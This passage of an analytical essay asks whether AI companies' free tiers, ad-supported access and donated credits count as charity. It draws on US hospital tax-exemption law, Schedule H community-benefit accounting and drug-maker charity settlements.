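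The Tenth Circuit's *IHC Health Plans, Inc. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2003) sided with the IRS. The court held that a health care provider must make its services available to the whole community, but that doing so for a fee is not enough. The provider must also offer an additional benefit, which the court called a "plus". This benefit must either support the work of publicly funded institutions or be something the community would probably not get without the tax subsidy. The court's examples included free or below-cost care, an emergency room open to everyone, and spending surpluses on research and medical training. The benefit must also be large enough to strongly suggest that the organisation's main purpose is to benefit the public.

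Health Plans did a few things of this kind, serving Medicaid patients and apparently running some free health screenings in 1999. The court thought this was far too little, because the insurer gave almost no free or below-cost care and did not subsidise premiums for people who couldn't afford them. The judges also wrote that selling to a broad part of the population is "as consistent with self promotion and profit maximization" as with charity, which directly answers the argument from 500 million users.

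However, the case does not settle the matter against OpenAI. Health Plans charged all its members a premium, while ChatGPT's free users pay no money. The Tenth Circuit distinguished selling at a discount, which profit-making firms often do, from selling below cost, and expressly left open whether an enterprise that sold everything at or below cost could qualify. OpenAI is not such an enterprise, because it sells subscriptions and advertisements, but its free service has a better claim to be charitable than the Minneapolis discount or the Utah insurance.

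Both courts were also judging whether a whole organisation deserved exemption, whereas a free chatbot is one activity of a taxed company that is not asking for exemption. The judgments don't bind AI companies, but their reasoning about what separates charity from trade is useful here.

### People in need and customers

A charity has to serve a charitable class, meaning a group large enough, or open enough to newcomers, that helping it benefits the public. A fund for any child in the county with a particular illness serves such a class, even if only three children qualify this year, but a fund for one named child does not. The 1969 hospital ruling allowed a class that left out people who could not pay, as long as the class was large enough that helping it benefited the community. Intermountain's two smaller insurers failed this test because they accepted only employees of firms with at least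 100 workers.

A group can be large and open without needing anything. Relieving need means supplying something that people lack and would not otherwise get, while serving customers means supplying something they want on terms that suit the seller, which may include a price of zero if the seller expects to gain in other ways. The product can be identical in both cases. Under an IRS memorandum that relies on the Minneapolis case, an applicant must show how it differs from ordinary commercial providers of health care.

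People can need a charitable service without being poor. A public library lends books to people of any income, and health and education charities may serve everyone too, so having wealthy users does not by itself disqualify a free chatbot. But a library has no premium version to sell to its readers and no shareholders who profit when readership grows, and without it many readers would have no free source of books.

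### A free tier open to everyone

A free tier is the version of a product that anyone can use without paying. ChatGPT's free tier easily meets the requirement of a charitable class. The harder question is how many of its users would otherwise go without.

Google's behaviour in late 2026 suggests that in rich countries the number is small. Google is a for-profit company with no charitable mission, and it gives away a version of its Gemini chatbot. From 9 October, people without a paid plan could use only Flash-Lite, the most basic of its three Gemini models (Google, *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*). Subscribers to the two most expensive plans lost nothing (Mehta, 2026, *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*). In November, Google made free an agent that can shop, call businesses and help manage a person's day (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini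 agent free*).

Ordinary competition therefore supplies free AI, and the seller decides how good it will be and how long to offer it. Free-tier users have no right to it comparable to a patient's right to emergency treatment. For people who could easily pay or switch to a rival, a free tier is a service to customers. It has a better claim to be charity where it reaches people with no comparable alternative, perhaps because no other company supports their language or operates in their country. OpenAI's free chatbot may well have pushed its rivals into offering theirs, but a company that enters a market with a very low price usually has the same effect.

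The IRS's treatment of hospitals raises a serious objection to all this. Under its 1969 standard, a hospital need only benefit the community to count as charitable. The IRS approved Hospital A although it charged nearly everyone and, outside emergencies, usually sent poor patients elsewhere. In 1983 the IRS went further and approved a hospital that had no emergency room open to everyone. If a hospital can charge most patients full price and still be a charity, it seems odd to refuse that status to a service that charges its users nothing.

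The best reply is that Hospital A earned its exemption through its community board, open emergency room and reinvested surplus. Selling medical care did not earn it, since Hospital B sold care too and did not qualify. The hospital in the 1983 ruling also treated Medicare and Medicaid patients and reinvested its surplus. The Tenth Circuit read the two rulings this way when it asked for a "plus" beyond the sale of care.

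The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of OpenAI's shares, so roughly a quarter of any profit that free users eventually help to produce is available for public purposes. The rest goes to Microsoft, employees and other investors. The Foundation's share benefits the public, but it comes from owning the company, and it would be the same if ChatGPT had no free version and earned the same profit.

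The objection is still partly right. The 1969 standard is loose, and a generous reader could find enough public benefit in a free service for a billion people to meet it. But the same reading would also cover Google's free chatbot, free email and search engines, and a definition of charity that broad would not help anyone decide which AI programmes deserve credit.

An open free tier would have a stronger claim to count as charity if a nonprofit with no paid version ran it, much as a library lends books. A company's free tier would also have a stronger claim if the company bound itself to maintain a stated quality of service for a stated number of years, even at a loss. The claim would be weaker if the company deliberately kept the free version poor to sell subscriptions, or offered it only where it expected to find buyers.

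### A free tier with advertisements

ChatGPT's free tier now carries advertisements. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in the United States in February 2026, for adults on the free version and on Go, the cheapest subscription, which costs $8 a month. More expensive plans have no advertisements. OpenAI chooses which advertisements to show based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. It doesn't give advertisers the chats, and advertisements are not supposed to appear near subjects such as health or politics. Free users can turn advertisements off, but then get fewer messages a day.

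OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly. By October it was selling advertisements in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising sales had reached a rate of $1 billion a year and that advertising helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion people. Google, by contrast, had no plans for advertisements in its Gemini app as of January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

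Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free digital content as barter, in which users supply attention and personal data in return for a service. They value the service at what it costs to produce, not at what it is worth to users. They also assume, for national accounting purposes and without testing it, that free AI chat tools are marketing for the paid versions. The description of barter seems right. Commercial television works the same way, and though it is free to watch and gives pleasure to millions of people, including many who are poor, hardly anyone would call a commercial broadcaster a charity for that reason.

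The advertising revenue per user is small, though. A billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each. Not all of those users see advertisements, so the figure for those who do is somewhat higher. If a user costs more to serve than the advertisements bring in, the company is still giving away the difference.

How the money is used also matters. A hospital can use the fees of paying patients to treat people who cannot pay. OpenAI similarly says that advertising pays for broader access. That claim would be much stronger if OpenAI committed the proceeds to better access for people who can't pay, and showed that it had spent them that way. At present, only users on the free and cheapest plans see advertisements. Letting free users turn them off without losing messages would also help, because watching them would then be closer to a voluntary contribution.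 If advertising ever covers the full cost of the free tier, the free tier will no longer be a gift, however useful it is.

### Free access for people who cannot pay

A programme that gives free access only to people who cannot afford to pay is the closest AI equivalent of charity care, the free or discounted treatment that hospitals give under a written policy. Such a programme would have met the Eighth Circuit's main objection to the Minneapolis pharmacy, that it made no provision for people who could not pay.

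The programme would have to supply something its users don't already have. Anybody can use the basic version of ChatGPT or Gemini, so there is little charity in offering it to poor people under a special name. Under Google's October change, people who can't afford a subscription get Flash-Lite, while subscribers can choose stronger models. Giving those stronger models to people who can't afford them would meet a need that the market has left unmet.

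The programme would also need a way to decide who qualifies. Hospitals publish income limits and ask patients for documents, but an AI company usually knows nothing about its users' incomes, and few people would want to send it their tax returns. The company could accept proof that a person already receives Medicaid or another benefit with an income test, or let clinics and public libraries hand out accounts. It could also open the programme to everyone in a low-income country. That would include some people who could have paid, but nobody would have to fill in a form that might put them off. All of these options would be open to anyone who meets the rule. A programme only for employees of the company's business customers would shut out everyone else, however low the employees' wages, and Intermountain's smaller insurers were denied tax exemption for much the same reason.

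Whether a discount counts as charity can depend on who receives it, even when the recipients are deserving. Tax Notes summarises an American tax case about a sewing-machine maker that gave discounts to different kinds of buyer. The court refused to treat discounts as charitable where they served to develop future buyers of home sewing machines, particularly the company's own brand, despite the company's long record of cash gifts. It did treat discounts to churches, hospitals and public agencies as charitable, because their main purpose was to help those organisations do their work and any benefit to the company was incidental.

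Free subscriptions for university students resemble the discounts that failed, because graduates are likely to have money to spend and habits that make them valuable customers. Accounts that a free clinic gives its patients are more like the discounts that passed. An offer that ends after three months and then requires a credit card is closer to a free sample, because a person who cannot pay for a subscription now probably can't pay in three months either.

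## Telling promotion from public benefit

A free offer can reach people who would otherwise go without and still be an advertisement. A company might give a poor school district its first AI tutor because the pupils need one, or because it expects the district to pay for it a year later. The IRS and the hospital associations have written rules for telling promotion from public benefit in hospitals' free classes and screenings.

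### What hospitals may not count

In its instructions for Schedule H, the IRS bars hospitals from reporting any activity that is provided "primarily for marketing purposes" or that is "more beneficial to the organization than to the community". Examples include a programme meant mainly to bring in more referrals of insured patients, and one open only to the hospital's own employees and doctors.

The current instructions join the two exclusions with "or", so either is enough to rule an activity out. The 2022 edition of the Catholic Health Association's *A Guide for Planning & Reporting Community Benefit* quotes the rule with "and". Under that wording, but not the current one, a hospital could report an activity it had designed as marketing if the community gained more from it than the hospital did.

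A hospital must also show that the community needs the programme, and its own opinion is not listed as evidence. It can point to a health needs assessment, or to documents or a request from a public health agency or community group that led it to start the programme. It can also show that unrelated charities or government bodies are partners in the work.

The IRS applies similar reasoning to training and donations. A hospital may report what it spends on training nurses if the graduates are free to work anywhere, but not if they have to join its staff. It may not report a payment it makes mainly for its own economic benefit, such as money it gives a town to prevent a property tax assessment.

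The Catholic Health Association adds some practical tests. A seminar on hip replacements doesn't count if the hospital runs it to persuade people who need the surgery to have it there. An activity also doesn't count if a "prudent layperson" would doubt that it really benefits the community, and the association's example is a health fair in or near an upscale shopping mall. An earlier list of questions in Health Progress included a "laugh" test, which an activity passes if it is unquestionably a service. These tests are informal, but they rely on the judgement of someone who didn't run the programme.

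The Nebraska Hospital Association's *NHA 2024 Community Benefits Report* (2024), which adapts the Catholic association's guidance, tells hospitals which activities to count as community benefit. A free clinic for uninsured people clearly counts, since few hospitals would pay to attract patients who can't pay them. A childbirth class that aims to win private patients clearly doesn't, because those are the customers a hospital wants. It is harder to judge pairs of activities that look nearly the same.

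| Counts | Does not count | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Childbirth classes for low-income and at-risk families | Childbirth classes for private patients, to increase market share | Who the class is for |
| A public service announcement with a health warning | An advertisement with a health warning, for marketing | The purpose of the message |
| A newsletter mainly about health and free health programmes | A newsletter that is mainly a marketing tool | The purpose of the newsletter |
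| A screening that can refer people to any suitable provider | A screening that refers people only to the host hospital and its doctors | Where people can go next |
| Research that adds to public knowledge | Research that only the hospital or its funder uses | Who gets the results |

Purpose is hard to observe, but two of these distinctions don't depend on it. An outsider can find out whether a screening refers people to other hospitals and whether researchers published their results.

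The Catholic Health Association's *Community Health Education* advises hospitals to count a screening only if there is evidence that it could improve the health of the people screened. The hospital must also arrange follow-up that they can get, including those with low incomes or no insurance, and refer them to providers outside its own organisation where any exist. By these standards, the free prostate examinations that MedStar offered at the church in Clinton would count if MedStar also helped men without insurance to get a biopsy and told them about doctors elsewhere.

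The association is also strict about how many people a hospital can claim to have served. One hospital had warned about childhood obesity on television, on radio and in the press in a metropolitan area of more than two million people, and asked whether it could report them all as people served. The association recommended counting only those who responded, for example by calling for more information. It added that the case for counting the campaign at all was strongest if it told people about help available across the community rather than only at the hospital.

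### Medicare's advertising rule

Medicare has its own rule about advertising, which is easy to misapply to charity. Under its manual, an organisation that treated Medicare patients could ask the programme to help pay for advertising that mainly presented "a good public image" and had some direct or indirect connection with patient care. It could not ask for help paying for advertising to the general public that was meant to attract more patients.

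The Provider Reimbursement Review Board (2003), which hears disputes over such costs, considered the case of a home-care company in Colonial Heights, Virginia, that had relied on two local hospitals for referrals until both set up their own home-care agencies in 1997. The company then ran a television advertisement for about two months, telling viewers that they could choose who cared for them and showing its name at the end. The advertisement fits both the company's argument that it was informing the public and the view of Medicare's contractor, which disallowed $7,391 because it thought the company was looking for patients.

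Medicare's administrator has taken a strict view in such cases. In 2000 the board allowed the cost of a home-care agency's radio spots because it found that they were mainly for recruiting staff, but the administrator reversed the decision. The administrator also reversed a board decision in favor of another agency, according to *Don't get nailed on awareness costs*.

Under the manual, the contractor should examine the content and placement of advertising that looks like public relations but may be an effort to attract patients. Someone judging an AI company's free training course could use the same method, checking how much of the course teaches the company's own product and whether the company offered it to potential customers.

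But the distinction between allowable and unallowable advertising determines which business costs a public insurer will share, not whether an activity is charity or marketing. Medicare would help pay for a campaign that only improved a hospital's image, while the Catholic Health Association treats a screening held mainly for goodwill as marketing. The rule does not come from the statute, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted in *Advanced Health Systems, Inc. v. Schweiker* (1981). Officials set it out in a manual explaining how they read the general cost regulations.

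### Do nonprofit hospitals advertise?

Nonprofit hospitals advertise about as often as for-profit hospitals. Ndumele, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of US Hospital Advertising and Association With Hospital Performance, 2008-2016*, matched a market research firm's records of advertising spending to an average of 4,569 general hospitals a year. About half of the hospitals spent at least $25,000 in at least one year, and total spending over the nine years was $3.39 billion. Annual spending rose from $335 million in 2008 to $448 million in 2016, and about a third of the spending was on television advertising.

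Nonprofits made up 66 percent of the hospitals that advertised and 51 percent of those that did not, partly because few public hospitals advertise. The study's figures imply that nonprofit hospitals advertised in about 49 percent of the years covered, for-profit hospitals in 46 percent and public hospitals in 23 percent. Advertisers spent an average of about $198,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of their average net income of $17.8 million.

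Hospital advertising could be a public service if it steered patients towards better care. The researchers tested this with data for 2016, adjusting for hospital size, income and region. They found no significant difference between hospitals that advertised and those that did not in overall ratings, patients' experience, readmissions or deaths. The one exception was among hospitals that advertised, where the biggest spenders had a death rate of 11.2 percent and the smallest spenders 12.7 percent. Comparisons at one point in time can't establish what advertising causes, and the data are ten years old.

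The study measured spending on television, radio, print and internet advertising, so it does not show how many free classes and screenings are really marketing. It does show that nonprofit status is no sign that an organisation has stopped competing for customers. The advertising disclosures in the 2026 House bill would also miss promotion that a hospital had recorded as community benefit.

The evidence on screenings as a way of finding customers is much thinner. Otis Brawley, a cancer specialist who worked at Emory University in Atlanta, has described an estimate made there that screening 1,000 men for prostate cancer at a shopping mall would lead to about $4.9 million in bills to Medicare and insurers, or $4,900 for each man screened. More would come later from the men's families. This is one doctor's account rather than a study, and bills are not profits. Even so, that much business could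 give a hospital reason to offer many free blood tests. The industry clearly knows about this incentive, since the form that the Catholic Health Association gives hospitals for listing their programmes includes "case-finding" beside marketing as an example of a programme that serves the organisation.

### Drug makers and patient charities

Drug companies have faced the same question with far more money at stake. Many Medicare patients must pay part of the price of an expensive drug. Suppose a drug costs $100,000 a year and the patient's share is $5,000. A patient who can't afford that share may not take the drug, and the company loses the sale. If the company covers the $5,000, Medicare pays the other $95,000.

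A federal law against kickbacks makes it a crime to pay people to buy something that a federal health programme will help pay for, so the company may not simply give the patient the $5,000. It may give money to an independent charity that helps patients with their share. In 2005 the inspector general of the federal health department set out conditions for such gifts:

- The company has no influence over the charity or its assistance programme.
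- The charity uses a consistent measure of financial need to decide whom to help.
- The charity helps patients whichever drug, doctor or supplier they choose.
- The company does not get data that would let it match its donations to sales of its own drugs.

In 2014 the inspector general added a warning about charities that define a disease fund so narrowly that it mostly covers one company's product.

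The Justice Department later alleged that several companies had separated their gifts from their sales only on paper. United Therapeutics paid $210 million in 2017 to settle such a case, and Actelion paid $360 million in 2018. According to the department, both companies gave to a charity called the Caring Voice Coalition and decided how much to give using its data on how many patients taking their drugs it had helped and how much it had spent on them. Actelion also gave free drugs to patients in need, but it excluded Medicare patients from that programme and sent them to the charity, so that Medicare paid for their drugs.

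Pfizer settled for $23.85 million, also in 2018. The department alleged that Pfizer raised the price of its heart drug Tikosyn by more than 40 percent in late 2015 and then worked with a charity to set up a fund for patients with the conditions Tikosyn treats. For the next nine months, nearly all the Medicare patients the fund helped were taking Tikosyn. The three companies settled without any court finding them liable.

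The donations helped patients get their medicine, which many could not have afforded otherwise. But having patients pay part of the price is one of the few checks on what a drug company charges, and the donations removed that check while Medicare paid the rest. The donations could therefore help sick people and still cost the public more than the amount donated.

The comparison with AI is limited because the kickback law covers purchases through federal health programmes, and a company that gives away chatbot subscriptions in the hope of future sales is usually doing nothing illegal. The comparison is closest where one person chooses the product and somebody else pays for it. For example, a teacher who uses a free AI tutor for a year may ask the school district to buy it with taxpayers' money. The inspector general's conditions are also useful because they concern facts, such as whether a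 company received data about its beneficiaries, that an investigator can establish without deciding what the company's executives wanted.

### Is a mixed motive a problem?

Almost every gift has more than one motive, and this may not matter. A pupil learns as much from a free AI tutor whether or not the company that provides it hopes to sell more. As early as 1910, a hospital secretary complained in *Who Benefits?*, a letter to the journal *The Hospital*, about a man who gave £20 to charity and spent nearly £10 advertising the gift, though the hospitals still received the full £20.

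In the hospital rules, the word "primarily" means that a programme may include marketing as long as marketing is not its main purpose. Under the Catholic Health Association's *Splitting Costs between Community Benefit and Marketing*, a hospital that set up a programme to meet a community need may count the whole cost as community benefit, even if the programme also brings in business. The hospital can show its original purpose with meeting notes or evidence that the idea came from a community group rather than the marketing department. If the idea came from the marketing department, the association recommends caution. Even so, a hospital that offers screening at an open house may count the staff and materials for the screening, but not the food and publicity.

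The association has also had to decide how much marketing to allow. It advised a hospital whose free health library included shop items and marketing material to estimate the share of space and time they took up. If that share was less than half, the hospital could count the rest of the library's cost. For example, if the library costs $100,000 a year and marketing and retail take up 20 percent of it, the hospital reports $80,000. If they take up 60 percent, it reports nothing, although $40,000 still goes to health information. The cut-off is crude, but it stops a hospital from attaching a little public service to a shop and claiming part of the cost.

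Putting a donor's name on a gift is usually harmless under these rules. Patients can use a hospital wing named after a bank without opening an account there. The IRS accepted something more commercial in 1966, when a company gave land for a public park and kept the right to use a view of the park as its brand symbol. The public still got the park, and the agency treated the company's gain as incidental.

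Under the Catholic Health Association's *Regarding Give-Aways* (2022), a hospital that screens children at a pre-school in a poor neighbourhood may count the books, dental kits and skipping ropes it hands out as community benefit, but not the magnets with its name on them, which only remind parents of the hospital. The association let another hospital count T-shirts with its logo because experience showed that they got children to join an exercise and nutrition programme.

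The objection is right that motives needn't be pure, but wrong to assume that a mixed motive is always harmless, as the drug cases show. Motive also affects how much credit a company deserves. If it would have given the product away purely to win customers, the public gains something, but the company has shared nothing beyond what its own interest required. This view appears even in a book for hospital marketers. HealthLeaders Media's *Community Benefit Reporting* (2009) quotes its author, Patsy Matheny, who hoped that community programmes would improve a hospital's image but said that their purpose was not "to bring market share into the hospital".

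"Primarily" is a reasonable standard for most AI gifts. Courts apply a stricter standard to kickbacks, where a payment can be illegal if even one of its purposes is to encourage purchases the government will fund. A standard closer to the kickback one makes sense when a company gives its product to people who influence how public money is spent, such as school administrators or officials who buy software.

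### Questions to ask about an AI gift

Five questions follow from these rules. None requires reading anybody's mind.

- **Can the recipient use a rival's product?** The inspector general required drug charities to help patients whichever drug they chose, and the Catholic Health Association wants screenings to refer people beyond the host hospital. A cash grant for AI training passes easily if the recipient can spend it with any supplier, as with the grants the OpenAI Foundation makes. Credits that work only with the giver's own model do not. These are product-tied gifts, because recipients can use them only with the giver's product.
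- **What happens to the price when the offer ends?** Hospitals can't count a screening that leaves uninsured people without follow-up, and the IRS excludes payments made mainly for economic benefit. An offer that turns into a full-price subscription after a year should raise suspicion. A permanent low price for people who can't pay is much better.
- **Who keeps the data?** The drug makers could not receive data that let them match gifts to sales, and Nebraska's hospitals can't count research whose findings stay in house. A tutor has to record what a pupil gets wrong in order to work. The company does not have to use those records to train its next model or to plan its sales.
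- **Which budget pays?** In the Catholic Health Association's *Fundraising and Sponsorship Events*, a hospital that sponsors a table at a charity event without restricting how the charity uses the money should pay from another budget, such as marketing. The association also recommends keeping community benefit staff out of the marketing department.
- **Does the company track recipients as sales leads?** This is the equivalent of case-finding, and of programmes that exist to bring in insured patients. A company may need to contact a school to fix a fault. If its sales staff get the school's details and a target for renewals, the gift is part of a sales campaign.

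Invented figures can illustrate the price question. Suppose a company gives each of five school districts 5,000 free licences for a year. Serving a pupil costs the company $10 a year, so the gifts cost $50,000 per district and $250,000 in total. The company then charges $60 a pupil. A district that renews pays $300,000 a year and costs $50,000 to serve, leaving $250,000, so one district renewing for one year covers the cost of all five gifts. If the company expects more than one district in five to renew, the offer is worth making as marketing, even with no charitable purpose. The example leaves out the cost of sales staff and support, but a company could do this calculation for a real programme, and probably already has.

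The answers will not always agree, and one bad answer shouldn't always rule out calling a gift charitable. A hospital's free clinic uses the hospital's own doctors, and nobody expects it to hand out vouchers for another hospital. Similarly, a company that gives rural clinics its own AI model may be giving what it is best able to give. The case for calling that charity is fairly strong if the clinics asked for help, the free access has no end date and the company's sales staff never see the list of clinics. The case is weak if the company chose clinics that belong to a large hospital chain it hopes to sign up as a customer.

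Budget labels are the easiest evidence to manipulate, since a company can move a promotion into its charitable arm without changing anything else about it. Records from before the launch are harder to rewrite. A first proposal that forecasts how many recipients will become paying customers is better evidence of a programme's purpose than the name of the department that later paid for it. Outsiders can usually learn from the published terms whether a gift works with rival products and what it will cost later. They would need the company's internal records to learn who proposed it and what the sales staff did with the recipients' names.

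## What the programme cost the giver

A company that announces $100 million in AI credits normally values them at their selling price. It may spend far less to honour them, since some recipients never use their credits and running the model costs less than the list price. Hospitals have the same gap between price and cost, so the IRS makes them report community benefit at cost, minus any money the activity brings in. An AI company could report its programmes the same way, though it would have to settle some questions that hospitals rarely face.

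### The table on Schedule H

Line 7 in Part I of Schedule H is a table with a row for each of eight kinds of community benefit.

| Category | What the hospital counts | Main revenue it subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Financial assistance | The cost of care it writes off under its written policy | State payments for uncompensated care |
| Medicaid | The cost of treating Medicaid patients | What Medicaid pays |
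| Other means-tested public programmes | The cost of treating patients on, for example, the state children's insurance programme | What those programmes pay |
| Community health improvement | Free clinics, classes and screenings, and the cost of needs assessments | Small patient fees |
| Health professions education | Training that is not restricted to its own staff | Tuition, and direct Medicare and Medicaid payments for training |
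| Subsidised health services | Clinical services that the community needs and that lose money | Patients' and insurers' payments |
| Research | Studies with public results that the hospital, a charity or the government pays for | Licence fees and royalties |
| Cash and in-kind contributions | Gifts to other organisations, restricted in writing to one of the purposes above | Usually none |

Critics dispute some of these categories, particularly the Medicaid shortfall. For each category, the hospital enters the total expense, the "direct offsetting revenue" the activity produced that year, the net expense, and the net expense as a percentage of the hospital's total spending. The columns for the number of programmes and the number of people served are optional.

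Offsetting revenue includes some gifts. If a foundation gives a hospital $1 million that it must spend on free care, the hospital has to subtract the $1 million, because the foundation bore the cost. The hospital subtracts nothing if the gift was unrestricted and it chose to spend the money on free care. Under the IRS's earlier *2008 Schedule H (Form 990) Instructions* (2008), a draft from the form's first year, hospitals did not subtract either kind of grant, so a hospital could claim credit for money that someone else had given specifically for free care.

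Under the current rule, if the OpenAI Foundation paid OpenAI to supply credits to schools, the company would have to subtract that payment from the cost it reports. Otherwise the public would hear about the same gift twice, once as the Foundation's grant and once as the company's own.

A category can also make money. In an example from the Catholic Health Association, a hospital spends $18 million on Medicaid patients and receives $20 million for them. It enters a net expense of zero, although the 2008 draft would have had it enter minus $2 million. The IRS has not made clear whether the $2 million gain should reduce the hospital's total for all categories, but the association recommends that it should. An AI company would likewise overstate its giving if it added up its loss-making programmes and left out the profitable ones.

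AI companies could borrow a test from the rules for subsidised health services. A service qualifies only if ending it would leave the community with too little of it or none, or would require the government or another charity to provide it. PYA's *Montana Community Benefit Guidebook Bootcamp* (2023), a training course from an accounting firm, also tells hospitals to leave out services that lose money because the hospital runs them inefficiently, so a loss alone does not make a service charitable.

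### Why cost replaced list charges

A hospital's list charges, or gross charges, are its full rates before discounts. Insurers negotiate lower prices, and Medicare and Medicaid set their own. A hospital that counted charity care at list charges could therefore claim to have given away money it had little chance of collecting. It could also double its reported charity by doubling its charges, without treating more patients.

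The Catholic Health Association has promoted standard accounting for community benefit since 1989, and the IRS adopted its approach for Schedule H. In 2010 the US Financial Accounting Standards Board also began requiring health care organisations to disclose charity care at cost in their financial statements.

The Catholic Health Association argues that cost is what a hospital spends, and that an auditor can trace it to the ledger. It contrasts this with opportunity cost, the value of what the hospital gave up. A hospital that gives poor patients parking vouchers reports what it costs to run the parking spaces, not the face value of the vouchers. One that lends a meeting room to a community group reports depreciation, utilities and security, not what a hotel would charge.

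Another reason is that the table's last column divides community benefit by the hospital's total expenses, which are costs. If community benefit were measured in charges, the percentage would have no clear meaning.

### From charges to cost

Multiplying the charges a hospital wrote off by the ratio of its total expenses to its total charges would give an estimate of their cost, but it would count some costs twice. For example, a hospital reports the full cost of training nurses in one row of the table. If the ratio also included that cost, part of it would be counted again in the charity care row.

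The IRS worksheet therefore removes several items first. Suppose a hospital has expenses of $1 billion and list charges of $3.7 billion. Its expenses include $30 million for activities other than patient care, such as selling food to visitors, and $20 million in state taxes on hospitals, which help fund Medicaid. They also include $45 million for training, research and other programmes that it costs separately, and $5 million for community projects such as housing, which it reports elsewhere on the form. Removing these leaves $900 million. The hospital also subtracts $100 million in charges for the separately costed programmes, leaving $3.6 billion. Dividing $900 million by $3.6 billion gives a cost-to-charge ratio of 0.25.

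If the hospital wrote off $120 million in charges under its assistance policy that year, the care cost it $30 million. If it also received $5 million from a state fund for uncompensated care, its net community benefit expense was $25 million, or 2.5 percent of its $1 billion in expenses. If it had paid a tax into that fund, it would have added the tax to its costs. If it had valued the care at list charges, it could have claimed $120 million, or 12 percent. With the unadjusted ratio of 0.27, it would have put the cost at about $32.4 million.

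A single ratio for the whole hospital is easy to calculate, but the Catholic Health Association warns that it can be inaccurate for small services. An operation and a blood test may have very different mark-ups. The IRS tells hospitals to use the most accurate method they have and to state on the form which one they used. The most accurate method is often a cost accounting system that tracks spending on each kind of patient. An AI company should find it easier than a hospital to estimate costs accurately, since it can usually measure how much computing each model uses. It should not apply the average margin on all its products to a programme that gives away only its largest model.

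Hospitals also add indirect costs, the shared expenses of buildings, administration and security. They can divide building depreciation among activities by floor area, for example, and billing office costs by patient revenue. A hospital without a system for this can calculate an indirect cost factor by dividing its total costs by its direct costs and subtracting one. If total costs are $1.40 for every dollar of direct cost, the factor is 0.4, and a class with $200,000 in direct costs is reported at $280,000.

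The association recommends a lower overhead factor for programmes that take place elsewhere and use the hospital less. A health day in a church hall, like MedStar's in Clinton, shouldn't be assigned the same overhead as a class in the hospital's lecture theatre.

### Unpaid bills and ordinary discounts

Hospitals cannot include bad debt in the table. This is money that a hospital billed, expected to receive and then wrote off because the patient didn't pay. Some of those patients were poor and others could have paid, but the hospital tried to collect from both, so the loss is hard to describe as a gift. Every business that sells on credit has similar losses.

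Excluding bad debt can be unfair to hospitals, since some patients who would have qualified for free care never complete the application. The IRS therefore has hospitals report bad debt in a separate part of the form, outside the table, where they estimate how much of it came from such patients and may argue that some of it is community benefit.

Hospitals also leave out discounts for prompt payment. A hospital might take 10 percent off for patients who pay within 30 days, because it gets its money sooner and spends less on collection. Patients qualify by paying quickly, whatever their income, so the discount is a commercial term. For similar reasons, hospitals leave out the reductions that insurers negotiate, and they leave out general discounts for uninsured patients unless the patient qualifies under the assistance policy.

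AI companies have close equivalents. They may charge less for a year's subscription paid in advance, offer volume discounts to large customers, or write off the unpaid invoice of a start-up that failed. A company could describe any of these as making AI more affordable, but none belongs in a total of what it has given away. A standard discount for nonprofits is harder to classify. If the nonprofit price still covers the cost of serving them, the net cost is zero under the hospital rules, however far that price is below the list price.

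### The same sum for AI credits

In a hypothetical example, a company announces $100 million in credits for nonprofits, valued at list price. Recipients use 40 percent of them, or $40 million. Running the models costs the company 30 percent of list price, so serving those recipients costs $12 million. The recipients also pay the company $2 million in fees, such as for storage or training. The company's net cost is $10 million, a tenth of the announced figure.

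The Schedule H calculation would end there. A company might also subtract the profit it expects from recipients who later become customers. Suppose that 2,000 organisations receive credits, that 200 of them become paying customers because of the programme, and that each brings in $30,000 of profit over the following years. Subtracting that $6 million leaves a net cost of $4 million. If 334 recipients became customers, about one in six, the programme would pay for itself.

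Hospitals don't have to subtract the profits a programme brings in through their other services. Offsetting revenue includes only revenue from the activity itself during the year, so a hospital whose free screening leads to profitable surgery still reports the full net cost of the screening. The IRS uses its marketing exclusion to keep out programmes that exist mainly to find customers, but that test is all-or-nothing. Subtracting the profits would show how much a programme with both charitable and commercial purposes cost its owner.

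The subtraction is weak because the $6 million is a forecast. It should cover only customers the programme won, since some recipients would have bought the product anyway, and only the company has the data to tell them apart. The company would have good reason to forecast low in public and high when asking its own managers for the budget. The $10 million is the better figure to publish and to compare with a hospital's, with the $4 million beside it as an estimate of the company's net cost.

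### What it costs to run the models

The 30 percent in the example is close to one figure reported for OpenAI. Muppidi's *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* cites a person with knowledge of the company's finances who put its "compute margin" at about 70 percent in October 2025, up from about 52 percent at the end of 2024 and roughly 35 percent in January 2024. According to Fortune (2025), this margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. At a 70 percent margin, serving paying users costs about 30 cents per dollar of revenue.

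Other figures for the same company show much lower margins. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, against a target of 46 percent. For the first quarter of 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, gives revenue of $5.7 billion and cost of revenue of $3.5 billion, mostly for running models. That is a margin of 39 percent, or a cost of about 61 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving the hypothetical credits would cost about $24.6 million instead of $12 million.

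The gap between 30 and 61 cents probably comes largely from free users. The compute margin covers only paying users, while a gross margin for the whole business probably includes at least part of the cost of serving free users. If so, 61 percent would be the wrong ratio for the credits, because it would include some of the cost of the free version of ChatGPT. A company that claimed both the credits and the free version as giving would then count that cost twice, just as a hospital would if it left nurse training in its cost-to-charge ratio.

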